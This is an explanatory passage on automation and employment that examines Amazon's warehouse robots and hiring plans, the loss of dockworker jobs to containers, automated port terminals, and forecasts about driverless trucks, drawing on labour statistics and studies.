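Employers in both cases sharply cut recruitment of young people, but existing workers fared differently. A German car plant that automated its welding still had other jobs to offer a welder. A telephone exchange with a new mechanical switch mostly needed technicians, and it hired men for that work. Operators in cities that adopted mechanical switching were only about 1 percentage point more likely than other operators to have a different job in the telephone industry ten years later. A worker's prospects seem to depend heavily on whether her employer has other work and is willing to give it to her.

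Young American women entering the workforce after telephone switching was automated mostly found other work, though some of it paid less. In Germany, business services grew as factories hired fewer young people. The German study found no fall in total employment, and the telephone study found one only in cities where the Depression was worst. The American robot study found a fall in the areas most exposed to robots. New work replaced the old reasonably well when other local employers were expanding, but automation did little to encourage that expansion.

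## Have robots reduced warehouse jobs?

American warehouses employed about 52 percent more people in 2025 than in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* (2026). Over roughly the same years, Amazon, the industry's largest employer, added about 800,000 robots worldwide. So robots have not reduced total warehouse employment, but they may well be holding down hiring. The best evidence comes from Amazon, whose workforce stopped growing after 2021 while it added many more robots.

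### What robots do to an order

Goods arrive at an Amazon fulfillment center by truck and go onto shelves. When a customer orders something, it has to come off the shelf, go into a package, and join other packages for the same area before another truck takes it away. BTW Media, a technology news site, follows this path in a long review of Amazon's robots. The work divides up roughly like this:

| Step | Robots | People |
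|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Little | Unload and identify goods |
| Storing | Drive units carry shelves to workers, and an arm called Vulcan fills some of them | Put most items on shelves |
| Picking | Drive units bring the shelves back, and Vulcan and another arm, Sparrow, take out some items | Take out most items |
| Packing | Machines make and seal some packages | Pack most orders |
| Sorting | Arms called Robin and Cardinal move packages | Deal with jams and odd cases |
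| Loading | Proteus, a mobile robot, takes carts to the dock | Load most trucks |

Robots are best at carrying things. In 2012 Amazon agreed to buy Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, for about $775 million. Kiva's robots, called drive units, slide under a tall set of shelves, lift it and take it to a worker, who no longer has to walk the aisles. The units navigate by markers on the floor, in an area people mostly stay out of. When an item falls or a unit breaks down, employees may have to close off a large area before going in to fix the problem, which blocks traffic and leaves pickers waiting.

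Packages are also fairly easy, because they have a regular shape and a label. Robin lifts one package at a time from a pile. In a 2023 paper, Amazon's researchers reported a 98 percent success rate over more than 200 million packages. BTW Media points out that a 2 percent failure rate would still mean 100,000 failed first attempts on a day with five million packages. Robots can retry some of these, and people have to sort out others.

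Loose items are much harder for robots to pick. A single shelf might hold a soft toy, a bottle, a book and a bag of cables, all partly hidden behind one another. Amazon tested Vulcan's picking system in one warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. In the last three months of the test, the software assigned it 6,561 items. It tried to pick 5,157 of them and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9 percent. But it skipped many items because it couldn't find a safe way to reach them, so it picked only 71.5 percent of those assigned. The first figure is useful for improving the gripper, but a manager deciding how many pickers to employ needs the second.

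Vulcan also puts items onto shelves, and by March 2025 it was shelving 224 an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. But it sometimes folded books against neighboring items and crushed light boxes. Such mistakes are worse than slowness because they create work for somebody else. Vulcan has probably improved since these trials, but when Amazon says that robots help with 75 percent of orders, it is counting orders that a robot carried across the building and a person then picked and packed.

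Humanoid robots have done very little of this work so far. The best-documented case is Digit, a two-legged robot that the logistics company GXO put to work in a Georgia warehouse in 2024. It lifts plastic bins off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. By November 2025, its maker, Agility Robotics, reported that Digit had moved 100,000 bins, only about 300 per working day. In a BMW factory in South Carolina, a humanoid made by Figure spent most of 2025 loading metal parts for welding. Both robots repeated one simple movement with standard objects, a job that wheeled machines and fixed arms can often do too.

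Automation also becomes less common as packages get closer to the customer. GeekWire reports that Amazon's delivery stations, where packages wait for drivers, are still mostly manual, and workers often sort and bag by hand. EcomCrew's *Amazon Wants Robots to Replace Your Delivery Driver* describes a leaked timetable for Project Tetromino, an internal plan to automate these stations. The timetable lists a $103 million pilot in 2028 and five more sites in 2029, each handling packages about 2.5 times as fast as current stations. Amazon has said that the leaked figures and dates no longer reflect its plans.

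### Amazon's robots, staff and plans

Amazon's annual reports and announcements give these totals:

| Year | Robots | Employees worldwide at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Purchase of Kiva | 88,000 |
| 2019 | 200,000 | 798,000 |
| 2022 | 520,000 | 1,541,000 |
| 2024 | about 1 million (June 2025) | 1,556,000 |

As of October 2026, the headline figures for Amazon in the Polish article *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (Spider's Web, 2026) were still one million robots and 1.6 million people. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks there may now be 1.5 million robots, about one for each employee. That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because most of the robots move shelves or packages and none does a whole job. The employee totals also include office staff and shop workers, and leave out the contractors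 who deliver most of Amazon's packages.

Until 2021, Amazon added both robots and workers, as one would expect while its sales were growing rapidly. Since then, its number of robots has roughly doubled or tripled, while its number of employees has hardly changed.

Amazon's managers apparently wanted this to continue. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on the company's robotics plans, drawing on interviews and internal documents. According to heise online's article on the report, *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*, the robotics team aimed to automate 75 percent of operations. Amazon expected to sell twice as many products by 2033 while employing over 600,000 fewer Americans than it would otherwise need. It expected to avoid creating about 160,000 of those jobs by 2027. The savings would be about 30 cents an item.

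According to the Times, Amazon executives hoped that robots would let them keep the company's American workforce at 1.2 million instead of expanding it to 1.8 million. Many readers mistook this for a plan to dismiss 600,000 people. Chain Store Age's *Amazon reportedly plans to replace 600,000 workers with robots* suggested that the company might cut its American workforce roughly in half.

The plan is still very ambitious. To sell twice as much with the same staff, Amazon would have to double the number of products per worker in about eight years, an increase of 9 percent a year. Amazon estimated that doubling sales without the new robots would take only 50 percent more people, so it evidently expected much of the improvement even without them.

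Amazon said that the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Udit Madan, its head of worldwide operations, said that the company has a record of using savings from automation to create jobs, such as those at rural delivery hubs. The first reply is reasonable, since companies write many plans they never carry out. But the same article describes a separate Amazon memo that called new robots "critical to flattening Amazon’s hiring curve over the next ten years", so the idea appeared in more than one document.

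The model for the plan is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that opened in 2024. Gizmodo reports that, according to the documents, the warehouse had roughly 25 percent fewer workers than it would have needed without automation, and Amazon intended to copy the design at about 40 sites. But an Amazon executive, asked whether a warehouse would employ fewer people as it gained robots, told Fortune (2025) "Not less", because robots let a building handle more orders and people have to deal with the errors. Both claims can be true, since a building that ships a third more orders with the same staff has 25 percent fewer workers than it would have needed for that volume without robots.

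Independent comparisons of staffing or pay at robotic and conventional warehouses are scarce. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal calculated that Amazon had fewer employees per facility than at any time in 16 years. That fits the documents, but Amazon had also been opening many small delivery stations, which would lower the average even without robots.

Amazon does not always keep using the robots it announces. In October 2025, the day after the Times report, the company announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms that combined three robotic stations into one. Greenawalt (2025) wrote in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, on Amazon's website, that Blue Jay could already handle about 75 percent of the types of items Amazon stores and would become a core technology at same-day delivery sites. By 25 February 2026, Amazon was no longer using Blue Jay in operations, according to a note at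 the top of the page, though it planned to reuse the underlying technology. A forecast of hiring in 2033 depends on many such machines, some of which will fail.

In October 2026, Amazon announced its largest holiday hiring plan ever, for more than 300,000 people. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* that this was 20 percent more than in 2025. Other retailers were cutting back at the time. Temporary workers would earn an average of $20 an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026).

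The 300,000 hires are good evidence that Amazon still needs many people in its busiest weeks. They are weaker evidence about permanent jobs, because many of those hired will leave in January or replace someone who has already left. Robots are also expensive to keep idle, so a company that needs extra capacity for six weeks will probably hire people, even if it automates most of its year-round work.

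### How jobs disappear without layoffs

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers. Over a year the number of parcels rises by 40 percent, and robots let each worker handle 60 percent more. The warehouse then needs 1,000 × 1.4 ÷ 1.6 = 875 workers, a fall of 12.5 percent.

If half the workers leave voluntarily each year, 500 go and the manager hires 375 to replace them, so nobody is laid off. Without the robots, the warehouse would have needed 1,400 people by the end of the year, and the manager would have hired 900. The robots have therefore eliminated 525 openings, none of which would appear in a count of layoffs.

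Turnover at Amazon has been far higher than this. In 2021 The New York Times estimated that the company had been losing hourly workers at about 150 percent a year before the pandemic, or three departures for every two jobs. At that rate, a warehouse could cut its workforce by 12.5 percent in a month just by not replacing people who left.

The figures in the example are invented but plausible. The Times reported in October 2025 that Amazon planned to install robots at a warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, that employed about 4,000 people. An internal analysis projected that the building would process 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer workers. With the full reduction, that would be 57 percent more items per worker. Amazon said the final number could change.

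Amazon announced about 14,000 layoffs in the week after the report, but *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) points out that those were corporate jobs. Warehouse automation has so far mostly affected potential new hires, as automation did in English bootmaking and German factories. These people may never know that a job would have existed. Warehouse staff turn over so fast, however, that the adjustment can take months instead of decades.

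### Warehouse employment since the pandemic

National warehouse employment boomed and then leveled off. The table combines the employment series with hours from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing* (2026) and output figures from its *Warehousing and Storage* page.

| Year | Employment (2017 = 100) | Hours worked | Change in output from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
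| 2019 | 119 | 2.45 billion | |
| 2022 | 185 | 3.69 billion | −1.2% |
| 2023 | 178 | 3.58 billion | −4.5% |
| 2024 | 181 | 3.62 billion | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 182 | 3.64 billion | +1.8% |

Warehouse employment grew by 55 percent between 2019 and 2022, as people stuck at home ordered more online. It fell by nearly 4 percent in 2023 and then recovered slightly.

Between 2022 and 2025, warehouse output fell by about 2.8 percent and hours worked fell by 1.5 percent, so output per hour fell slightly. If robots had caused the job losses, output per hour should have risen. The end of the pandemic boom is therefore enough to explain the losses up to 2025.

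This argument depends on the measure of output, which is poor for warehouses like Amazon's. A company that stores its own goods doesn't bill anyone for storage, so the statistics could easily miss a large gain in its warehouses' efficiency. Robots at Amazon may also have reduced hiring there while less automated companies took on more people.

Employment has weakened since. In January 2026 warehouses had 55,000 fewer jobs than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that are not seasonally adjusted. After that the decline slowed. The bureau's *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage* (2026) puts the seasonally adjusted total at 1,845,800 in June, and the bureau's preliminary count for November was 1,836,400, about half a percent lower. Hiring was weak almost everywhere by then. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that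 American employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000.

The number of private warehouses, meanwhile, rose from 23,480 in the third quarter of 2025 to 23,904 in the second quarter of 2026. Automation could explain why there are more buildings and fewer workers, but so could companies opening smaller sites or having too little business to fill the ones they own. The bureau has not yet published productivity figures for 2026, which would help distinguish between these explanations. If output per hour rose sharply while jobs fell, automation will be a much better explanation than it was for 2023.

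### Injuries and the pace of work

Robots have changed warehouse work more clearly than they have changed the number of warehouse jobs. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injuries at more than 140 American Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe injuries than conventional ones.

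George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary of the study, defines severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are mainly sprains, strains and damage from repeated movements, which often put workers on lighter duties. The increase was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

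Whether total injuries rise depends on how common each kind was to begin with. With severe injuries down 40 percent and less severe ones up 77 percent, the total falls only if severe injuries originally made up more than about two-thirds of it. For every 100 full-time workers, American warehouses in 2025 had 1.4 cases that kept people off work and 2.5 that led to a transfer or restricted duties. Applying the study's percentages to those rates would raise the combined number by about 35 percent. This is only a rough guide, since the national figures already include many robotic warehouses.

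Amazon's own figures are more favorable. The company said injuries were 8.5 percent lower at its robotic warehouses than at its others in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The two comparisons cover different years, and Amazon may have improved its workstations in between. Neither comparison is an experiment. Robotic sites mostly handle small items, and conventional ones handle more of the bulky goods that are likely to cause serious injuries, so what people were lifting may explain some of the difference in severe injuries.

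The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some said they had to pick two or three times as many items an hour as workers elsewhere. Robots bring the shelves to them, so they walk less and spend more time reaching and grasping. Some complained of burnout, and others of "zoning out". People who post about their jobs are not a random sample, but their accounts offer a plausible explanation of how the same robots could prevent falls and cause strains.

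### How many workers become technicians?

Amazon presents robots as a route to better jobs. In an article on its website, Amazon's chief technologist for robotics wrote that since 2020 the company had committed more than $1.2 billion to training over 300,000 employees, including in robotics and engineering. That averages about $4,000 each. The article doesn't give the number of trainees who moved into technical jobs, so readers can't tell whether the training leads to more skilled work.

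Reporters have found a similar pattern at a large Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, which has hundreds of robots. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the work there now involves more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that some employees have moved into technical roles. Its title is a senior manager's answer when asked whether robots could eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own. The monitoring work ranges from repairing a robotic arm, which takes training, to picking up a shampoo bottle that has fallen in a drive unit's path, which does not.

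The Times reported that more than 160 robotics technicians worked at Amazon's Shreveport warehouse and earned at least $24.45 an hour, about 25 percent more than the $19.50 starting wage for most other workers. Amazon planned to employ 2,500 people there, so technicians would make up only about one worker in fifteen. If those 2,500 are 25 percent fewer than a conventional warehouse would need, the robots have also removed the need for more than 800 other workers. That is about five jobs avoided for each technician employed, even if every technician's job is counted as new, although conventional warehouses have technicians too.

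According to the same report, about 5,000 people went through Amazon's apprenticeship in robot maintenance between 2019 and late 2025. That is fewer than one for every 200 people in its American workforce, and because turnover is high, the total number who worked there over those years was several times larger than that workforce. Other employees will have reached technical jobs by different routes, and robots also support engineering and manufacturing jobs outside the warehouses. But an ordinary picker has had little chance of becoming a technician, and most pickers who stayed have kept picking, at a faster pace and with less walking.

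## Did containers and driverless trucks eliminate dock and driving jobs?

Britain lost more than 90 percent of its dockworker jobs between 1961 and 2001, largely because ships began to carry goods in containers (El-Sahli and Upward, *Off the Waterfront*, 2017). The United States had more truck drivers in 2024 than in 2014, although many forecasters in the 2010s expected them to be the next large group to lose their work to machines.

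### Loading a ship by hand

Until the 1960s, most manufactured goods crossed the sea as thousands of separate sacks, crates, barrels and bales. Trucks brought them to the dock, where workers unloaded them and sorted them in a shed. Other workers stacked them on a pallet or in a sling, and a winch lifted each load into the ship's hold. There a gang took the load apart and stowed it piece by piece so nothing would shift at sea. At the destination port, another gang did all this in reverse.

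Under the contract in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960), the smallest gang that West Coast employers could use for loose cargo had nine people: a boss, a winch driver, a hatch tender to guide the loads, two people to attach them and four in the hold. If people had to move the goods by hand, the gang needed two more for unloading or four more for loading. A ship with five hatches could therefore need 65 people in the loading gangs alone, with 13 at each hatch.

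Greenwald writes in *The Political Economy of Containerization* that loading or unloading a ship in 1950 took hundreds of men and sometimes weeks. Under the old West Coast rules, a pallet that arrived ready to load might have to be taken apart on the dock so that dockworkers could rebuild it.

A container is a steel box that workers fill with goods at a factory or warehouse, often far from the sea. A truck or train takes it to the port, a crane lifts it onto the ship in a few minutes, and nobody touches the contents until the box reaches its destination. The port no longer needs anyone to stow sacks, but it still needs people to operate cranes, drive containers around the yard, keep records and lash the boxes to the ship.

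In 1965 dock labor could load about 1.7 tons an hour onto an ordinary cargo ship, and by 1970 a container crew could load 30, according to figures that Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller published in 2016. If the crews were comparable, a port would have needed almost 18 times as much cargo to keep the same number of people loading ships. Containers also spread quickly. The first container ships reached Britain in 1966, and within ten years containers carried 80 percent of the British trade that could go in them.

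New York's losses were just as sudden. Marc Levinson reports in his book *The Box* that dock work in Manhattan fell from about 1.4 million working days in 1963–64 to about 127,000 in 1975–76. Much of the cargo had moved across the harbor to New Jersey, which had room for container yards. This drop therefore overstates the loss for the whole port, but it is about right for somebody who lived near the Manhattan piers and wanted to keep working there.

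On the American West Coast, dock jobs eventually came back. About 15,000 dockworkers there went on strike in 1971, and by 1973 a new contract covered 13,000. In 2022 their union represented 22,000. These counts may not cover the same occupations, but trade with Asia grew enough to make up for a steep fall in the labor needed per ton of cargo. The recovery took decades, and most of the dockworkers of 1971 had retired by then.

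### Who got the guarantees?

Dockworkers had strong unions and could stop a country's trade, so they got far more protection than hand spinners or telephone operators did. On the West Coast, the union now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. Employers could use smaller gangs, larger loads and whatever machines they wanted, as long as they did not overwork or endanger anyone. In return, they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million.

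The $29 million fund paid for pensions, other benefits and a guaranteed number of hours' pay each week. Only dockworkers and clerks who were already fully registered qualified. The guarantee applied only when new methods reduced their hours, not when trade slumped. Partly registered workers and casuals, who took leftover shifts, got no guarantee, and neither did anyone who joined later.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the industry's savings during the contract at about $200 million. If that is right, the workers' fund received about 15 cents of every dollar saved. Most of the compensation went to existing union members, although the jobs the union gave up would have been held by future dockworkers.

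The agreement was easy to keep at first. Cargo for the Vietnam War helped maintain hours, and the first contract ended with little need for the wage guarantee. Later in the decade, containers reduced work much more sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) of Pacific dockworkers describes the strike that followed, which closed West Coast ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972.

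The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered workers (class A) and 18 hours to partly registered ones (class B). But employers capped their spending on the guarantee at $5.2 million a year. Divided among 15,000 workers, that is about $350 each, or roughly two weeks of the class A guarantee at the wages of the time. The plan could help workers through a few slack weeks, or a minority through a long slump, but it could not have supported the whole workforce for long.

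Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that the dockworkers had suffered "a temporary setback", according to Air Freight News. Fairley had reason to judge the 1960 negotiations kindly because he had taken part in them, but the later growth in West Coast jobs supports his view. He was writing about the union's members, however, and not the casual workers, who had no guarantee to tide them over.

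The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, resisted automation for longer and won a more generous guarantee. From the mid-1960s, New York employers guaranteed regular dockworkers 1,600 hours' pay a year, and later 2,080, which is full-time. Employers financed the payments largely through charges on cargo, and a tax on containers was still supporting some New York dockworkers in 2005. Newcomers fared worse, because the commission that licensed New York's dockworkers closed its register to new applicants in 1966.

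| Guarantee | Who had it | Who paid | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast, 1960 | Fully registered workers at the time | Employers, $5 million a year | Class B, casuals, later recruits |
| West Coast, 1972 | Classes A and B | Employers, up to $5.2 million a year | Casuals |
| New York, from the 1960s | Regular dockworkers | Employers, through charges on cargo | Casuals, newcomers |
| Britain, 1972–1989 | Registered dockworkers | Port employers | Workers at ports outside the scheme |

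The British guarantee covered jobs as well as income. After 1972, employers could not force a registered dockworker out, although he could choose to leave with a generous payment. If his firm went bankrupt, another had to hire him. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989, and within three years employers had made more than 7,200 dockworkers redundant.

El-Sahli and Upward used census records to follow dockworkers in England and Wales from 1971 to 2011 and compared them with similar men in other unskilled occupations. Job guarantees kept the dockworkers employed until 1989. Even afterwards, the dockworkers did no worse in the labor market than the other men.

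That is a good result for the guarantees, but it is less encouraging than it sounds because unskilled British men did very badly from the 1970s onwards, as the researchers point out in LSE Business Review. The British census also doesn't ask about pay. In the mid-1960s a full-time docker earned about 30 percent more than the average male worker, so a man who left the docks for an ordinary unskilled job could have lost a lot of income without appearing to do worse in this comparison. Still, the guarantees gave dockers time, and one who was 45 when containers came into wide use could reach retirement age before the scheme ended.

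### Where did the cargo handling go?

Workers still had to pack and unpack containers, and the unions fought to keep that work. In 1969 the ILA won a rule giving its members the job of packing and unpacking mixed loads within fifty miles of New York's port, but the rule covered only a fifth of the port's container traffic. On the West Coast, most containers arrived already packed from the factory. The ILWU and the Teamsters, who represented many warehouse workers, competed for much of the remaining work.

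The 1972 West Coast settlement imposed a tax on containers packed or unpacked near the ports by workers outside the dockworkers' union, to discourage employers from using them. The tax was $1 for each long ton of cargo. A federal judge ruled it illegal within months. Packing and unpacking moved to factories and inland warehouses, where people usually earned less than dockworkers. Some of today's warehouse jobs therefore consist of work once done on the docks, though few dockworkers followed it inland.

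Containers also let factories move away from ports. In 1964 two-thirds of British exports came from within 75 miles of the port that shipped them, because moving loose goods over land was slow and expensive. Levinson (2006), in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975*, argues that cheap freight removed many factories' reason to be in New York and contributed heavily to the city's industrial collapse after 1967.

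The port districts of East London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, a fifth of all the jobs there. El-Sahli and Upward attribute this to the closure of the docks. But the port industry of England and Wales employed no more than about 150,000 people in 1961, so most of the lost jobs must have been in nearby factories, warehouses and shops. Some of those jobs would have disappeared anyway, because British manufacturing was also shrinking in many places without a port.

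Between 1961 and 2011, the share of adults with a job fell by about 4 percentage points more in districts that had contained a major port than in other districts. The ports employed more manual workers to begin with, so the two groups of districts aren't fully comparable. Still, replacement jobs evidently did not appear where the old ones had been. Felixstowe, a small port outside the job guarantee scheme, gained the most and within a few years handled more containers than any other port in Britain. The guarantee protected registered dockworkers, but it also put the ports that employed them at some disadvantage.

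### Automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach

Containers reduced the number of dockworkers, and terminal operators have since begun to automate the cranes and vehicles that the remaining workers operate. Computers can direct the vehicles that carry containers around the yard and the cranes that stack them. Work on the ship is harder to automate, especially lashing, which is also some of the most dangerous work in the port.

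Ports have been slow to automate. The US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) found automated cargo equipment at four of the ten largest American container ports and at nine of ten large foreign ones. Only about 4 percent of the world's container terminal capacity had any automation at the start of the 2020s.

Most of the argument over automation and dock jobs has been about two American terminals. TraPac in Los Angeles began using automated equipment in 2014, and Long Beach Container Terminal followed in 2016. During contract talks in 2022, the employers and the union each paid for a study of what had happened to jobs there. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) was the employers' study, and *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022) was the union's.

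| | Employers' study | Union's study |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Total paid hours at each group of terminals | Hours per container, and hours on the dock relative to hours on ships |
| Main result | Hours rose 31.5% at the automated terminals and 13.9% at the others, 2015–2021 | 572 full-time jobs lost a year in 2020 and 2021 |
| Explanation of the extra cargo | Automation made the terminals more efficient | The terminals grew and took cargo from others |

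These results are compatible. Nacht and Henry also report that the two automated terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled. If containers doubled and hours rose by 31.5 percent, each container took about a third less labor. The employers' claim that automated terminals worked up to twice as fast is based on a chart of containers per hour of union labor. Doubling that rate means halving the labor needed per container, and the union objects to that reduction.

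Suppose a port moves 1,000 containers with 1,000 hours of work, and one terminal moves 100 of them in 100 hours. That terminal automates and takes another 100 containers from its neighbors. It now moves 200 containers in 131.5 hours, 31.5 percent more work than before. The other terminals move the remaining 800 containers in 800 hours. Total hours at the port fall nearly 7 percent, to 931.5, even though hours rise at the terminal that automated. The French factories that bought robots grew at their rivals' expense in much the same way.

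The port's total traffic grew by more than 30 percent between 2015 and 2021, so the other terminals gained hours too. But the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) shows that the two automated terminals' share of containers doubled, from about 9 percent in 2013 to 18 percent. Flaming and Burns concluded that most of this increase was cargo diverted from other terminals.

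The second measure compares hours worked on the dock with hours worked on ships. Lashing and similar shipboard jobs have changed little, so hours on ships are a rough indicator of how much cargo a terminal handles. If dock hours fall relative to ship hours, automation has probably replaced dock labor. This method gives an estimate of 572 to 627 jobs lost, equal to between 4 and 5 percent of the roughly 13,000 people who work on these docks in a typical year.

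The union and the employers still disagree about what would have happened without automation. The union's figure assumes that the same cargo would have come through Los Angeles and Long Beach. The employers argue that the two ports have almost no room to expand and were losing business to Canada and the East Coast, so packing more containers onto each acre saves jobs that would otherwise leave. This argument was reasonable in 2021, when at times a hundred ships were waiting offshore and any extra capacity was valuable. It is less persuasive in a normal year, when a container that an automated terminal turns away can usually go to the terminal next door.

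The employers' choice of years also helps their case, because the period starts with terminals in transition and ends with a record surge in imports. But their count of hours worked excludes mechanics, who have more to do at an automated terminal, and this may weaken their case. In 2008 the union accepted robotic terminals partly in exchange for maintenance work on the new equipment.

Most of the port's terminals had not automated, so I would not put much weight on the growth of its whole workforce, which the employers also cite. That workforce grew by 11.2 percent between 2015 and 2021, compared with 8.4 percent at other West Coast ports.

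GBH's *Workers at America's busiest ports are fighting the robots* (2022) reports that no registered dockworker lost a job to automation in 2020 or 2021. An eligible union member who can't find full-time work, for whatever reason, gets up to 40 hours' pay a week until retirement. The losses fall on the two ports' more than 10,000 casual workers, who get no health benefits from the job. They take the shifts that registered workers leave, often for years, because they need to accumulate hours to become registered. With fewer shifts, they wait longer, and some will give up.

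Automation has also created some new work. GBH interviewed a former marine clerk who now watches driverless vehicles and cranes on six screens and sorts out breakdowns, which happen two or three times a shift. She enjoys the work but worries about how many clerks and dockworkers automation has replaced. The 2023 West Coast contract made this monitoring a separate job, called automation clerk.

### Automated ports elsewhere

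Some foreign terminals cut far more jobs. At Port Botany in Sydney, the Patrick terminal introduced automated vehicles in 2014, and within two years its workforce fell from 436 to 213. Executives at Shanghai's Yangshan terminal say automation reduced labor costs by 70 percent. Auckland, by contrast, abandoned its automation program after productivity fell.

Nacht has said that demand for workers is growing at the port of Rotterdam, where automation began in the 1990s. In *Why does the U.S. lag other nations so badly* (Schmidt, 2022), he said the port had 8,000 unfilled positions. That figure covers all jobs in the port, so it doesn't show how many workers the automated terminals need.

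Automation often disappoints terminal operators too. In a 2017 McKinsey survey, respondents said automated terminals had operating costs 15 to 35 percent lower than conventional ones but were 7 to 15 percent less productive. Flaming and Burns cite the lower productivity as evidence against automation. But productivity here means roughly how much cargo a terminal moves, and a terminal can move less cargo while employing far fewer people. GAO looked for research on the effects of port automation since 2018 and found too little to support broad conclusions.

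Automation was one of the main issues in the International Longshoremen's Association's three-day strike on the East and Gulf coasts in October 2024. In February 2025, members ratified a six-year contract that raised wages by 62 percent and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may add partly automated cranes, but according to news reports at the time, they must also hire a dockworker for each one they add.

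Under the guarantees of the 1960s, New York employers paid existing dockworkers even when there was no work for them, and the jobs disappeared as those workers retired. A requirement to staff each new crane, by contrast, also keeps jobs open for new workers. Shipping companies and their customers bear the cost. American Action Forum's *The U.S. Port Competition Problem* criticizes the contract for raising labor costs while limiting automation at ports that already perform poorly. Automation alone probably would not fix their performance, since Schmidt reports that three of the four American ports with automated equipment also rank low.

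### The forecasts about truck drivers

In October 2016 a truck built by Otto, a start-up that Uber had recently bought, carried 50,000 cans of beer about 120 miles along a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the back. That December, White House economists estimated that automated vehicles could threaten 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs, or between 1.3 and 1.7 million, but they did not say when. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warned that by 2030 driverless trucks could eliminate the need for up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million drivers in the United States and Europe.

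These forecasts mostly treated truck driving as highway driving. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who had worked as a long-distance driver for his research, divided the industry more carefully in a 2018 report. He expected computers to take over highway driving first. Human drivers would bring trailers to a yard near the highway and collect them from another at the far end, because city streets and loading docks were much harder to automate.

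On that assumption, Viscelli estimated that about 294,000 long-distance drivers were at risk. Around 211,000 of them hauled full trailers for companies with modest pay and high turnover. The other 83,000 drove between the depots of parcel and freight companies and had some of the best jobs in the industry. Viscelli expected new local driving jobs but feared many would be badly paid.

Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, used a different method and reached a similar estimate, that automation of long-distance driving threatened perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, roughly a fifth of heavy-truck drivers. They pointed out that the popular figure of three million or more truck drivers includes people who deliver parcels in vans or sell goods along a route. Drivers of heavy trucks also inspect their vehicles, secure and sometimes unload freight, handle paperwork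 and deal with customers, and many of them work locally.

Truck drivers' other tasks protect their jobs less than they might seem to, because someone at a depot can inspect a truck or strap down its load without riding along. The distance a driver covers matters more to the number of jobs. Suppose a 600-mile trip takes eleven hours, and a computer does all the driving except for an hour at each end, which local drivers handle. Human driving time would fall to two hours, so freight would have to grow to five and a half times its current volume to keep total driving hours for people the same.

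Cheaper freight is unlikely to create enough extra trips to replace the driving hours lost to automation. If drivers' pay is 40 percent of the cost of a trip, automating nine of the eleven driving hours lowers that cost by about a third, before counting the cost of the automated system. The price elasticity of demand for freight would have to be above 4 to make up for the lost hours. The small estimates suggest that few drivers face automation, but those who do could lose most of their work.

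The estimates also depend on where the trucks can drive. Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav calculated in 2022 that automated highway driving could replace up to 94 percent of long-distance drivers' hours if the trucks worked in all weather, but about 10 percent if they ran only in the warm southern states. If trucks can eventually drive themselves on city streets too, local drivers' jobs will also be at risk, and Viscelli's estimate will be too low.

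### Driverless freight so far

Commercial driverless trucking in the United States started in the southern states. Kodiak Robotics supplied trucks that haul sand on private roads in West Texas and New Mexico for oil and gas drilling. Aurora began carrying freight on the public highway between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. By October 2025 its trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a human driver, though for much of that time an observer sat in the cab at the truck maker's request.

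Aurora planned to have hundreds of trucks on the road by the end of 2026. Even 500 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would total 100 million miles a year, compared with roughly 190 billion for all American tractor-trailers. If a human driver covers 100,000 miles a year, those 500 trucks would do the work of about 1,000 people in an occupation of about two million.

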